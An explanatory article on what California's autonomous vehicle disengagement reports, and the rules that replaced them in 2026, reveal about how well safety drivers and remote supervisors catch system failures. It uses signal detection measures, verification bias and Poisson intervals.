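# What autonomous vehicle disengagement records reveal about measuring human oversight

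## What it means to measure a human supervisor

In a disengagement, a self-driving car switches out of autonomous mode and, in most cases, a person takes over. Companies that test these cars on public roads put a trained employee, the safety driver, behind the wheel and log when control changes hands. In California, companies had to report these events to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. The last full set of reports covered more than 9 million miles of driving, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Several statistical studies have used the reports to judge the cars by tracking disengagements per mile as the software improves. Because a takeover is also a person's action, the reports also bear on how reliably a supervisor catches the system's failures. A supervisor here means anyone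 responsible for noticing when an autonomous system goes wrong and stepping in.

One takeover shows why the answer is hard to get from a log. On 19 October 2018, a Waymo minivan was driving itself through Mountain View at about 21 miles per hour. According to Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), a car on the left began to move into the minivan's lane to get around a box truck. The safety driver took manual control "out of an abundance of caution" and started to change into the lane on the right. A motorcycle had just entered that lane at about 28 miles per hour to overtake. The two vehicles collided, and the motorcyclist went to hospital.

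In Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), the company's chief executive said that the driver had not seen the motorcyclist. Waymo also simulated what the software would have done if the driver had not taken over. In the simulation, the minivan slowed, moved over slightly within its own lane and hit nobody.

These few seconds are publicly documented because somebody got hurt. If the right-hand lane had been empty, the takeover would have left at most one row in a disengagement log. The California DMV's form, the *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement*, has columns for the date, the vehicle, who initiated the disengagement, the type of road and the facts that caused it. Companies could be brief about the facts. Consumer Watchdog, a Californian advocacy group, has quoted entries such as "Precautionary takeover to address planning." A row like that shows that a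 person took control on a certain day on a certain kind of road. It doesn't show whether the car was about to fail, or whether the person had understood the scene and chosen a sensible manoeuvre. It also provides no evidence about the moments when the driver should have taken over but didn't.

### Who supervises, and what they have to notice

A supervisor's job varies a good deal with the kind of automation. The usual terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts vehicles into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation).

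At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road the whole time. For example, a Level 2 system might follow the lane and the car ahead in a motorway traffic jam. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* describes the driver as always ready to take control "with or without warning". Taking control without warning is the more demanding part, because the driver has to notice silent failures, which the system does not announce.

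At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all of the driving under certain conditions, and the person has to take control when it issues a takeover request. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that this handover, unlike at Level 2, gives an inattentive driver some time to get ready. An earlier edition of the standard, from SAE International (2016), put that time at several seconds or more, during which the system keeps driving. A Level 4 system has to reach a safe state by itself when operating in the conditions it was designed for.

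Safety drivers fit awkwardly into this scheme. Their cars are designed for Level 3, 4 or 5, but their job is closer to Level 2, because testing is meant to find out whether the car can do without them. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 rules, a test driver is expected to monitor the surroundings, supervise both the vehicle and the driving software, and be able to take over at any moment.

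When no one is in the driver's seat, people elsewhere may still help. The same rules distinguish a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the vehicle information or advice, sets it a new goal, or alerts it that it needs to come to a safe stop. Remote assistants often step in only when the vehicle meets something it cannot handle. Success rates for answering these calls should not be ranked alongside success rates for spotting failures the vehicle does not report, because they measure different abilities.

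### Four outcomes and three rates

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat monitoring as a signal detection task in which the supervisor gathers evidence until there is enough to warrant intervening. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, classifies each situation by whether a failure needed intervention and whether the supervisor intervened in time. An intervention here is any act that stops, corrects or replaces what the system is doing. A takeover is an intervention in which a person assumes control of the vehicle.

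Take an invented example. A safety driver rides through 1,000 merges, and somebody with perfect knowledge sorts them afterwards.

| | Supervisor intervened in time | Supervisor did not |
|---|---|---|
| A failure needed intervention | Caught failure: 16 | Missed failure: 4 |
| No failure needed intervention | Precautionary intervention: 24 | Rightly left alone: 956 |

A missed failure is one that needed intervention and did not get it in time, even if no harm followed, for example because the other car braked. A precautionary intervention is one where the system would have coped without help. The Mountain View takeover was precautionary if Waymo's simulation is right. But Waymo had an obvious interest in the result, and any such simulation depends on assumptions about how the other drivers would have behaved.

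Three rates follow from the table:

- Catch rate = caught failures ÷ (caught failures + missed failures) = 16 ÷ 20 = 80%
- Share of interventions that were needed = caught failures ÷ (caught failures + precautionary interventions) = 16 ÷ 40 = 40%
- False alarm rate = precautionary interventions ÷ (precautionary interventions + situations rightly left alone) = 24 ÷ 980 ≈ 2.4%

The last two rates describe the same 24 takeovers, and either one alone gives an incomplete picture. A critic can point out that most of this driver's takeovers were unnecessary, while a defender can point out that the driver left the car alone in more than 97% of the merges where it needed no help.

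The catch rate on its own is a poor score, because a supervisor can raise it to 100% by never letting the car drive. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, warns that a test which counts only the errors people catch "rewards suspicion". Its remedy is to combine the catch rate and the false alarm rate into two new quantities. Write z(p) for the point on a standard normal curve that has a proportion p of the area below it. Then:

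- Sensitivity: d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)
- Criterion: c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Sensitivity is the ability to tell failures from harmless situations. The criterion is reluctance to act, and a higher value means a more reluctant supervisor. The driver in the table has a sensitivity of about 2.81 and a criterion of 0.56. Now imagine a jumpier colleague who catches 19 of the 20 failures but also takes over in 120 of the 980 harmless merges. The colleague's catch rate is 95%, which looks much better than 80%. Yet the sensitivity again comes out at 2.81. Only the criterion has moved, to −0.24. The colleague is no better at seeing trouble, just quicker to grab the wheel, and Mountain View is a reminder that grabbing the wheel has risks of its own. (A supervisor who catches everything has a catch rate of 1, which makes z infinite. The paper's fix is to add one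 half to the number caught and one to the number of failures.)

How jumpy should a supervisor be? Signal detection theory has an answer to this as well. Counting only the costs of mistakes, the supervisor does best to intervene once the evidence favours "failure" over "no failure" by this factor:

(harmless situations ÷ failures) × (cost of a needless intervention ÷ cost of a missed failure)

In the example, harmless merges outnumber failures by 49 to 1. If missing a failure is 49 times as bad as a needless takeover, the factor is 1, and the driver should take over as soon as the evidence favors failure even slightly. If a miss would probably kill a pedestrian, the driver should take over even sooner. So a very good supervisor may produce a log full of takeovers that turn out to have been unnecessary.

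The false alarm rate remains difficult to measure for driving as a whole. An analyst can count merges, but a full journey has no natural units, so the number of situations "rightly left alone" depends on how finely the analyst divides it. Needless takeovers per mile or per hour are a workable substitute, but calculating d′ requires the false alarm rate itself.

### Why a log cannot yield a catch rate

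In the example, the driver's log records 40 interventions in 1,000 merges. The four missed failures left no entry because the driver didn't intervene. A takeover that comes too late does leave an entry, so a real log may record a few misses as if they were catches. A log also doesn't usually separate the 16 needed takeovers from the 24 precautionary ones. California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covered only disengagements that followed a detected technology failure or that safety required. But when the state dropped the reports in 2026, California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* described them as including "precautionary or routine interventions" and as offering no meaningful insight into safety.

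Suppose that somebody does the sorting anyway and establishes that 16 takeovers were needed. The catch rate is still out of reach, because of a simple identity:

needed takeovers per merge = failures per merge × catch rate

The driver in the table met failures in 2% of merges and caught 80% of them, which gives 1.6 needed takeovers per 100 merges. A driver who met failures in 8% of merges and caught 20% of them would have the same rate. Their logs could be identical, even though over 1,000 merges the first driver would miss 4 failures and the second would miss 64. Knowing the exposure, meaning the miles, hours or tasks over which somebody counts events, does not help, because it gives the takeover rate but not the failure rate or the share of failures caught. A falling takeover rate could therefore mean that the car is failing less often or that the driver is noticing a smaller share of its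 failures.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) finds two kinds of error in disengagement data. Drivers sometimes step in needlessly because they doubt the car can handle a new traffic pattern or because the ride is uncomfortable. In other cases, neither the car nor the driver recognises a dangerous situation, and luck prevents any harm. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also says the data are likely to underrepresent failures of individual sensors, partly because undetected failures that cause no crash may never be reported.

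Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors recommend a biopsy, the definitive check for prostate cancer, only to men whose blood level of a certain protein is above a threshold. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out that this leaves little information on how many men below the threshold have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that when only the positive cases get the definitive check, the test appears to catch more than it does. A company that reviews only crashes and its drivers' takeovers has the same problem. If one of the four missed failures in the example ended in a crash, the company would count 16 catches out of 17 failures and calculate a catch rate of 94%, when the true rate is 80%.

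Companies' internal logs may contain somewhat more information. *Mutual Benefit* (2024), which argues for sharing autonomous vehicle data with the public, reports that safety drivers are usually asked to log failures even when they do not need to take over, for instance when the car detects an object that is not there. These entries fill in part of the right-hand column of the table, but they cannot include failures that the drivers did not notice, which matter most for a catch rate.

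### From noticing to acting correctly

A catch rate also combines several steps into one number. The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it means, decide to step in, do so in time, and take the right action. The catch rate covers only the first four steps, so the quality of the action needs a separate measure. If each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the supervisor intervenes in time in about 81% of failures (0.95⁴) and intervenes correctly in about 77% (0.95⁵). Nearly a quarter of the failures do not get the right response, even though no single step looks weak.

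Gaube and colleagues describe a similar chain but add an earlier condition, that the relevant information must be available. A safety driver can see a car merging but can't see that the software has misjudged the car's speed until the minivan does something odd, and by then part of the available time has gone. Understanding depends on experience and on expectations about the system. Those expectations also affect noticing, since people tend to monitor a system less well once it has usually worked, which psychologists call automation complacency. The supervisor then needs the authority and the means to act, and a remote assistant who sees what is about to happen may have no brake pedal.

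The Mountain View driver did well on several of these steps. He quickly noticed the merging car, decided what to do and moved, so he would have scored well on reaction time. But he had not noticed the motorcycle, and if Waymo's simulation is right, he had also misjudged how the minivan would respond to the car. Acting in time conflicted with acting correctly. At 21 miles per hour the minivan was covering more than nine metres every second, and checking the right-hand lane would have left him less time to avoid the car on the left.

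Finding the weak step matters because the remedies differ. A clearer alert may help a supervisor who does not notice failures, but it will do little for one who notices them and waits too long because the company discourages needless stops.

A takeover request alerts the driver to a problem, so an experiment that sounds an alarm and times the response measures only the steps after noticing. Disengagement logs include takeovers both with and without such a request. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* separates passive disengagements, which the car initiates after detecting a problem, from active ones, which the driver initiates when the car has detected nothing. Only the active ones are evidence that a person noticed anything unaided. California's form recorded who initiated each disengagement, so a reader could often tell the two kinds apart.

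## Reading a disengagement report

California first required disengagement reports in its 2014 rules for testing autonomous vehicles. California DMV (2014) defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode either when the car or a person detected a failure of the technology, or when safe operation required the test driver to switch the mode off and "take immediate manual control of the vehicle". Switching to manual to park at the end of a shift did not have to be reported.

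This definition excluded failures that nobody noticed at the time, even if an engineer found them in the car's data the next day. A company could therefore file a complete and honest report that left out every failure its drivers had missed.

Companies had to start keeping records as soon as they received a testing permit. By 1 January each year they sent the DMV a report on the twelve months to the end of November, broken down by month. The 2014 version had to give the kind of place where disengagements happened (interstate, freeway, highway, rural road, street or parking facility), what caused them, such as weather or roadworks, and whether they resulted from a planned test. It also had to give the miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode and the time between an alert to the driver and the driver taking control.

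The version of the rule in force until 2026, in the California Code of Regulations, no longer required the elapsed time or the note about planned tests. Companies had to report whether the autonomous technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated the disengagement. The definition also covered cars with nobody at the wheel, if safety required somebody to deactivate the technology. Because the 2014 rule did not require companies to report the initiator, readers may not be able to trace driver-initiated takeovers back to the first filings.

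The reports left out driving on private roads, in other states and in simulation, as well as any system below SAE Level 3, the California DMV explained when it released the last set. They therefore excluded the Level 2 systems in ordinary cars, whose drivers have to notice silent failures all the time. They also excluded driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers, so disengagements in a company's commercial fleet did not appear in its report. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them with passengers.

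### What one entry can support

In the earlier entry "Precautionary takeover to address planning", "planning" means the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed, so the company traced the trouble to that part rather than, say, a sensor. "Takeover" suggests that a person took control. If the initiator column lists the test driver, the entry is some evidence that the driver was watching and reacted to something.

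"Precautionary" is harder to use because it is the company's own label and the description doesn't explain it. The car may have been about to cut across another vehicle, or only to brake a little late for a red light. The driver may have caught a failure or taken over needlessly, and a careful company might call both precautionary. To tell which it was, a reader would need to know at least the speed, the distance to other road users and when the trouble began, but the rule didn't require companies to report any of these.

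The reports also didn't have to include anything about the driver. Companies reported miles by vehicle, so ten takeovers could come from ten alert drivers or from one nervous one. A reader can't tell whether a takeover happened in the first hour of a shift or the eighth. An employer could match the entries to its staff schedules and calculate each driver's takeover rate, but an outsider with only the DMV files can't.

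### Who decides that safety required a takeover

If the takeover was only a precaution, the company may not have had to report it. The rule covered takeovers that safe operation "requires", which can be read in at least two ways. A company can judge the need by what the driver could see at the time, or by working out afterwards what the car would have done without the takeover. The Mountain View takeover was arguably necessary on the first reading, because a car was moving into the minivan's lane, but unnecessary on the second, given Waymo's simulation.

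The Robot Report, a trade publication, notes that each company decides what counts as a disengagement. That choice can change the count substantially. Suppose the hypothetical safety driver in the 1,000-merge example made those 40 takeovers over 10,000 miles, and 16 were needed. A company that reports every takeover files 40 disengagements, or one per 250 miles. A company that replays each takeover in simulation and reports only the needed ones files 16, or one per 625 miles. The second company's record looks two and a half times better, even though the car, driver and roads are the same.

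A company can also change the count before anyone writes a report, through the instructions it gives its drivers. Telling them to take over whenever they feel uneasy raises the number and probably makes testing safer than telling them to wait until they are certain, which means some takeovers will come too late. Ranking companies by miles per disengagement rewards those that tell drivers to wait.

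The California DMV did not settle the matter, because its 2026 description of disengagements includes precautionary takeovers and so is broader than the rule's text. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the companies were also questioning the value of the data, although it was then the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public.

### What researchers did with the reports

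Early analysts used miles driven in autonomous mode as their measure of exposure and calculated rates per mile. In the first filings, which covered September 2014 to November 2015, Google (whose project later became Waymo) drove 424,331 of the 460,097 miles, or 92%, so any industry-wide average largely reflected Google's cars.

Later filings have the opposite problem, because a small company with many disengagements can dominate the total. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* counts 39,000 disengagements over 14 million miles from 2019 to 2022, or one every 359 miles. That average may not match any actual company's rate. If one company drives a million miles with 20 disengagements and another drives 10,000 miles with 5,000, their combined rate is one every 201 miles, but the first company's rate is one every 50,000 miles and the second's is one every 2 miles.

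U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) sorted the written descriptions in disengagement reports by cause and tested whether AI language models could do this consistently. The leading causes included wrong predictions of what other road users would do, inaccurate detection of objects, and faults in motion planning. Localization, the car's estimate of its own position, accounted for 9%.

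An engineer can use such a list to decide what to fix. It is a poor guide to how often each kind of failure happens, because the list includes a cause only if the car or the driver detected the problem. A low percentage could mean that a fault is rare or that drivers seldom notice it.

The elapsed times in the early reports measure how quickly drivers reacted to an alert. Under the 2014 rule, the clock started when the driver "was alerted of the technology failure", so it left out the time the driver would have needed to notice the failure unaided. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) compared the times that companies reported from 2015 to 2017 with how quickly people brake in cars and on motorcycles. The comparison makes sense for failures that the car announces.

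Suppose a car drifts towards a parked lorry without giving any warning. The driver notices after 3 seconds and grabs the wheel 0.8 seconds later. The whole delay is 3.8 seconds, but with no alert to measure from, the company might report a reaction time of 0.8 seconds. A driver who never noticed would have no reaction time to report, so a fleet's average could stay below one second even if its drivers missed most of the failures that came without a warning.

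Even when the car announces a failure, a reaction time means little unless the reader knows how much time the driver had. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a centre divider and a traffic sign. As the California State Assembly recounts, federal investigators found that the diagnostic software could mistake a tiny rounding error for a mismatch in the car's location. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV later gave Pony.ai its permit back on condition that a safety driver was on board. If the same fault had happened again, that driver would have had at most 2.5 seconds to understand the situation and steer. A two-second reaction would have left almost no time to steer, though on an empty, straight road it might have been fast enough. Companies never had to report the time available, so a reader can't tell from the reaction times how many takeovers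 came soon enough.

### The last full set of reports

The final annual reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. According to the California State Assembly's figures, 4.192 million of the more than 9 million test miles were driverless. For the year before, California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives a total of 4,498,066 miles, of which 552,895 were driverless.

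This shift makes a simple comparison between the two years misleading. The share of miles with a safety driver on board fell from 88% to a little over half. If the safety drivers took over exactly as often per mile in both years, and the driverless cars reported no disengagements, disengagements per test mile would still fall by more than a third. Anyone using the files to study supervisors has to exclude the driverless miles first.

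Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives counts from the DMV files for three companies:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The three mileages add up to about 4.7 million. That is close to the total for all cars with a safety driver, so the figures probably leave out driverless testing.

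The California DMV stated that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Zoox's reported rate is three times as good as Waymo's and more than ninety times as good as Nuro's, but the three companies may have tested on different roads, given their drivers different instructions and read the rule differently. Zoox's rate is also quite uncertain because it rests on only 20 events.

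Consumer Watchdog also said that Nuro "was unable to go 700 miles without human intervention". Nuro averaged 646 miles between disengagements, so some stretches were probably much longer. The total can also include disengagements that the car initiated, and the same press release describes Waymo's events as the computer disengaging.

Nuro's change over time deserves more attention than its rank. It reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025, so its rate per mile roughly tripled. The software may have got worse, or Nuro may have moved to harder roads. The drivers may also have become more cautious or better at spotting trouble, or the company may have started reporting takeovers it would once have left out. These explanations imply very different things about how well the drivers were supervising, and the totals are consistent with all of them.

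### What replaced the reports in 2026

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules on 28 April 2026. The rules replaced disengagement reports with four other kinds of report and kept crash reports.

| Report | What leads to an entry | Driving covered |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A person takes over in response to a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing with a safety driver; deployed Level 3 vehicles |
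| Immobilizations | A driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane and cannot continue, and somebody has to retrieve or drive it | Driverless testing; deployed Level 4 and 5 vehicles |
| Hard braking | The system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds and loses at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more | All testing |
| Miles travelled | Any driving in autonomous mode | Testing and deployment |

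The final text delays the new reporting duties for testing companies by 120 days, and California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reporting. The first quarterly reports on deployed vehicles were due by 30 September. Since the last disengagement reports stopped at the end of November 2025, neither system appears to cover takeovers during the almost nine months in between.

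The system-failure report is the closest successor to the old disengagement report, and it depends just as heavily on the test driver. One sentence in the final text requires companies to report "all" failures of this kind, which could be read to include those that drivers missed. But the California DMV clarified that companies must report a failure only when a test driver responds to it by taking over or bringing the car to a safe stop. A failure still goes unreported if the driver doesn't notice it and the car keeps going.

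It is less clear whether companies must report a takeover when the system is working but drives poorly. For example, a car whose sensors are clean and whose computers are running normally might try to merge into a gap that is too small. Under the old rule, the driver's takeover counted if safety required it, whether or not anything had malfunctioned. The new definition, in the California DMV's final text, covers a "malfunction" that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving "on a sustained basis", including situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

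A company could argue that choosing a bad gap is degraded performance and report the takeover. The required list of causes gives this reading some support, because it includes software issues and the actions of other road users. The company could also argue that the software worked as built and that one bad merge didn't stop it from driving, and leave the takeover out. This narrower reading seems to fit the text better, and it fits the DMV's stated wish to leave out "operational decisions or conservative safety practices". In a letter about the draft, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), called the new term "entirely subjective" and perhaps even more of a problem than "disengagement".

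The uncertainty about which takeovers to report makes oversight harder to measure. A car that confidently picks a bad gap in traffic gives no warning, so the driver has to notice the mistake unaided. Analysts can learn the most about unaided noticing from these takeovers, but they are also the ones a company has the strongest case for leaving out of its report.

The new rule is stricter in one respect. Companies must report these failures even if their simulations predict that the car would have avoided a crash. They must also give the time and the coordinates, accurate to about 11 metres of latitude. But the rule no longer requires them to report who initiated the takeover, so outside readers have lost the column that showed whether the car warned the driver or the driver noticed the problem. The DMV can ask for up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before an event, which might settle the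 question in a particular case.

The car's own instruments can supply the measurements for the hard-braking reports, so no person has to notice the event. The thresholds correspond to sudden, firm braking, since 5 m/s² is about half the acceleration of gravity and 3 m/s is nearly 7 miles per hour. Each entry includes the kind of object that the system reacted to, and the options include "no recognized object", so the reports may reveal cars that brake for nothing.

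Hard-braking reports are less informative about supervision. The rule covers only braking by the system in autonomous mode, so there is no entry if an alert driver takes over before the system brakes, or if the car fails to detect a pedestrian and doesn't brake. SFMTA pointed out that hard braking can reflect an excellent response to a sudden event or a failure to drive defensively beforehand. The agency also objected to covering only roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more, because almost no streets in San Francisco, apart from freeways, have limits that high. The final rule kept that restriction, so it leaves out most of the streets where a test car is likely to meet pedestrians.

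Immobilizations don't depend on somebody in the car spotting a subtle error, because the failure is a vehicle standing in the road. Companies must report how long it stood there before a person drove it, which may help to measure how quickly people respond. But the definition is narrow. It excludes a driverless car that keeps moving when it should stop, and it may also exclude stops that end without anybody having to retrieve or drive the car. The California State Assembly reports that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and they eventually completed their trips.

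The mileage reports give the miles driven, which are needed to calculate rates for all of these events. They separate testing with a safety driver from driverless testing, which removes one way the old totals could mislead. SFMTA had also asked for miles by county and large city, so that analysts could compare testing in similar places, but the final rule for testing requires only totals for each vehicle. A company could therefore improve its rates by moving its cars from city streets to quiet suburbs, even if its software and supervisors were no better.

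Monthly reports should reach the DMV sooner than annual ones. An event on 1 December 2024 did not become public until the agency released the annual reports in February 2026. It is unclear how much of the new data the public will see. Under the final text, companies submit a second version with confidential business information removed, and this redacted version "may be subject to disclosure" under California's public records law.

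## Calculating an intervention rate

In 2020, Waymo reported 21 disengagements in 628,839 miles of testing in California (Crowe, 2021, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*). Dividing the miles by the disengagements gives a rate of one every 29,945 miles. This rate is imprecise because chance affects any count this small. With the same cars, drivers and roads, another year might have produced 16 or 27 disengagements.

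A Poisson model shows how far chance could have moved the count. It assumes that events happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If μ is the expected number of events over some distance, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

To get a 95% interval, an analyst looks for two values of μ. At the lower one, 21 or more events would happen only 2.5% of the time. At the upper one, 21 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. A spreadsheet can find both from the number of events, n:

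- Lower limit = CHISQ.INV(0.025, 2n) ÷ 2
- Upper limit = CHISQ.INV(0.975, 2n + 2) ÷ 2

For 21 events, the limits are 13.0 and 32.1. Dividing Waymo's miles by these limits gives a range from one disengagement every 19,600 miles to one every 48,400.

The width of the interval depends on the number of events, so a long distance with few events still gives a rough estimate. Crowe ranked the companies by miles per disengagement, with Waymo and Cruise (then owned by General Motors) in the lead and the Chinese company AutoX "a distant third". Adding intervals changes the picture:

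| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 | 19,600 to 48,400 |
| Cruise | 770,049 | 27 | 28,520 | 19,600 to 43,300 |
| AutoX | 40,734 | 2 | 20,367 | 5,600 to 168,000 |

AutoX's true rate could have been much better than the other two or much worse. Two events are too few to tell.

The method also works for a count of zero, where the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 3.7. Cruise announced that it had no reportable disengagements in the last three months of 2020. If it drove a quarter of the year's miles in those months, its true rate could have been as high as one disengagement every 52,000 miles.

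Some changes are too large for chance to be a likely explanation. In 2019, Waymo averaged one disengagement every 13,219 miles, over more than 1.4 million miles. That implies roughly 110 disengagements and an interval of about 11,000 to 16,000 miles per disengagement, well below the interval for 2020. Something had changed, but the interval accounts only for chance, so it can't identify the cause.

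### Miles that don't belong together

The model's constant rate is a strong assumption for a test fleet. When the 2020 figures came out, Waymo objected that its testing "spans different vehicles, software platforms, testing environments and objectives", as Crowe reported.

Routes are the easiest of these to illustrate. Suppose a company tests in a city and its suburbs for two years:

| | Year one: miles | Year one: interventions | Year two: miles | Year two: interventions |
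|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 100,000 | 20 | 40,000 | 10 |
| Suburbs | 100,000 | 2 | 160,000 | 4 |
| Total | 200,000 | 22 | 200,000 | 14 |

The overall rate improved from one intervention every 9,091 miles to one every 14,286, even though interventions per mile rose by 25% in both the city and the suburbs. This happened because the company moved most of its driving to the easier roads. Applying the year-two rates to the year-one mix of roads gives 27.5 interventions instead of 22, which shows the deterioration.

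Real differences between places may be as large. Templeton (2021), in *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, compared Waymo's 30,000 miles per disengagement in California with about 130,000 miles between "contact" disengagements in Chandler, a mostly suburban city in Arizona. Templeton, who had worked for the company until 2013, thought the two figures probably used different measures. If they used the same measure, California's roads would have to be much harder to drive than Chandler's.

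Software versions and weather can also violate the assumption of independence. A faulty release may cause the same kind of takeover in many cars until engineers replace it, and a storm may cause five takeovers in one afternoon. Twenty-one disengagements might then reflect only six or seven separate problems, and the Poisson interval would be too narrow. A change in the drivers' instructions partway through the year can also shift the rate.

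Monthly counts offer a rough check on whether the disengagement rate is constant. In July 2016, Waymo's cars had 24 reportable disengagements in 74,346 miles (Waymo, 2016), compared with 14.5 expected at that year's average rate. If the rate were constant, a given month would be that bad only about 1.4% of the time, but about one year in six would include such a month. July alone is therefore weak evidence that the rate had changed. Several such months would call for a model in which the rate varies over time. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses both constant-rate and varying-rate models to work out how much testing a fleet needs.

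The usual remedy is to calculate a separate rate for each type of road, software version and set of instructions. These rates are less precise because each is based on fewer interventions. For example, the four suburban interventions in year two give an interval from one every 15,600 miles to one every 147,000.

### What a falling rate can mean

Even a precise rate from uniform driving mixes the car's performance with the driver's. Adding precautionary interventions to the identity for needed takeovers gives:

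reported rate = failure rate × catch rate + precautionary rate

The failures that the driver doesn't catch are the ones that endanger people:

missed failures = failure rate × (1 − catch rate)

This simple version assumes that the company reports every timely intervention and counts no late ones. Even so, the first equation has three unknowns on the right and only one published number on the left.

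Take a fleet whose reports fall from 2.0 to 1.0 per 10,000 miles in a year, with 0.2 precautionary interventions per 10,000 miles throughout. In year one the cars fail twice per 10,000 miles and the drivers catch 90% of the failures. At least three different second years fit the reports:

| Per 10,000 miles | Failures | Catch rate | Reports | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 2.0 | 90% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
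| Year two, drivers as good as before | 0.89 | 90% | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Year two, drivers slightly worse | 1.0 | 80% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Year two, drivers much worse | 1.6 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Reports halve in every row, but missed failures may have fallen by more than half, stayed the same or quadrupled. More miles would narrow the Poisson interval around the 1.0 figure but would not help to choose between the rows. That choice requires a separate estimate of the missed failures.

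Published analyses often skip this step. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* treats the disengagement rate as a proxy for the car's reliability, and says that the car informs the driver of the failure. If the car always did so, the catch rate might well be high and steady. But *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), which models disengagements from the same state programme, notes that test drivers also disengage on their own judgement. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) includes those driver-initiated events and still uses the overall rate to represent the AI's reliability.

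*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) converts disengagements into crashes. It equates one disengagement every 60,000 miles with one potential accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles, or one potential accident for every 12.5 to 50 disengagements. Any fixed ratio like this would give the same accident estimate for all three versions of year two in the fleet above, although the worst version has nine times as many missed failures as the best.

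### A better car with a less attentive driver

In the row where the drivers are slightly worse, the cars fail half as often as in year one, but nobody is any safer. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, explain how this can happen. They treat the car and its supervisor as one system. The rate of failures that other road users are exposed to includes the car's failure rate multiplied by the rate at which the supervisor misses those failures or responds to them wrongly.

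Koopman and Osyk argue that the two factors are linked, because people supervise differently depending on how often the car fails. If it fails every few minutes, the driver expects trouble and stays alert. If it almost never fails, even a poor supervisor may be good enough. The dangerous period is in between, when the car still fails often enough to hurt someone but too rarely to keep the driver alert. A company that relaxes its supervision as its cars improve could therefore be doing so during this period.

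A small drop in drivers' attention can cancel out an improvement in the car. If the car's failure rate halves but drivers miss twice the share of failures, failures go uncaught as often as before. This happens when drivers who caught 90% of failures now catch 80%, or when drivers who caught 99% now catch 98%, a drop that would be very hard to detect.

The effect also has a limit. In year one, drivers missed 0.2 failures per 10,000 miles. If the cars improve until they fail fewer than 0.2 times per 10,000 miles, drivers will miss fewer failures than in year one even if they catch none. So if the remaining failures are no more severe, a tenfold improvement in this car would outweigh any loss of attention, but a twofold improvement might not.

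Koopman and Osyk's curves of supervisor performance are hypothetical, so they don't show where the dangerous stretch begins for a real fleet. But their argument establishes that a safety case for road testing needs evidence about the supervisors as well as the car. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* similarly warns that disengagements in the public data may become rarer as drivers come to trust a car, even if the car itself hasn't changed.

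### When a trend is still useful

An engineer might reply that the rate can be useful inside a company without being a perfect measure. The company's engineers know which software each car was running, where it drove and what instructions the drivers had. If the routes and instructions stay the same while the software changes, a fall in interventions is reasonable evidence that the software has improved.

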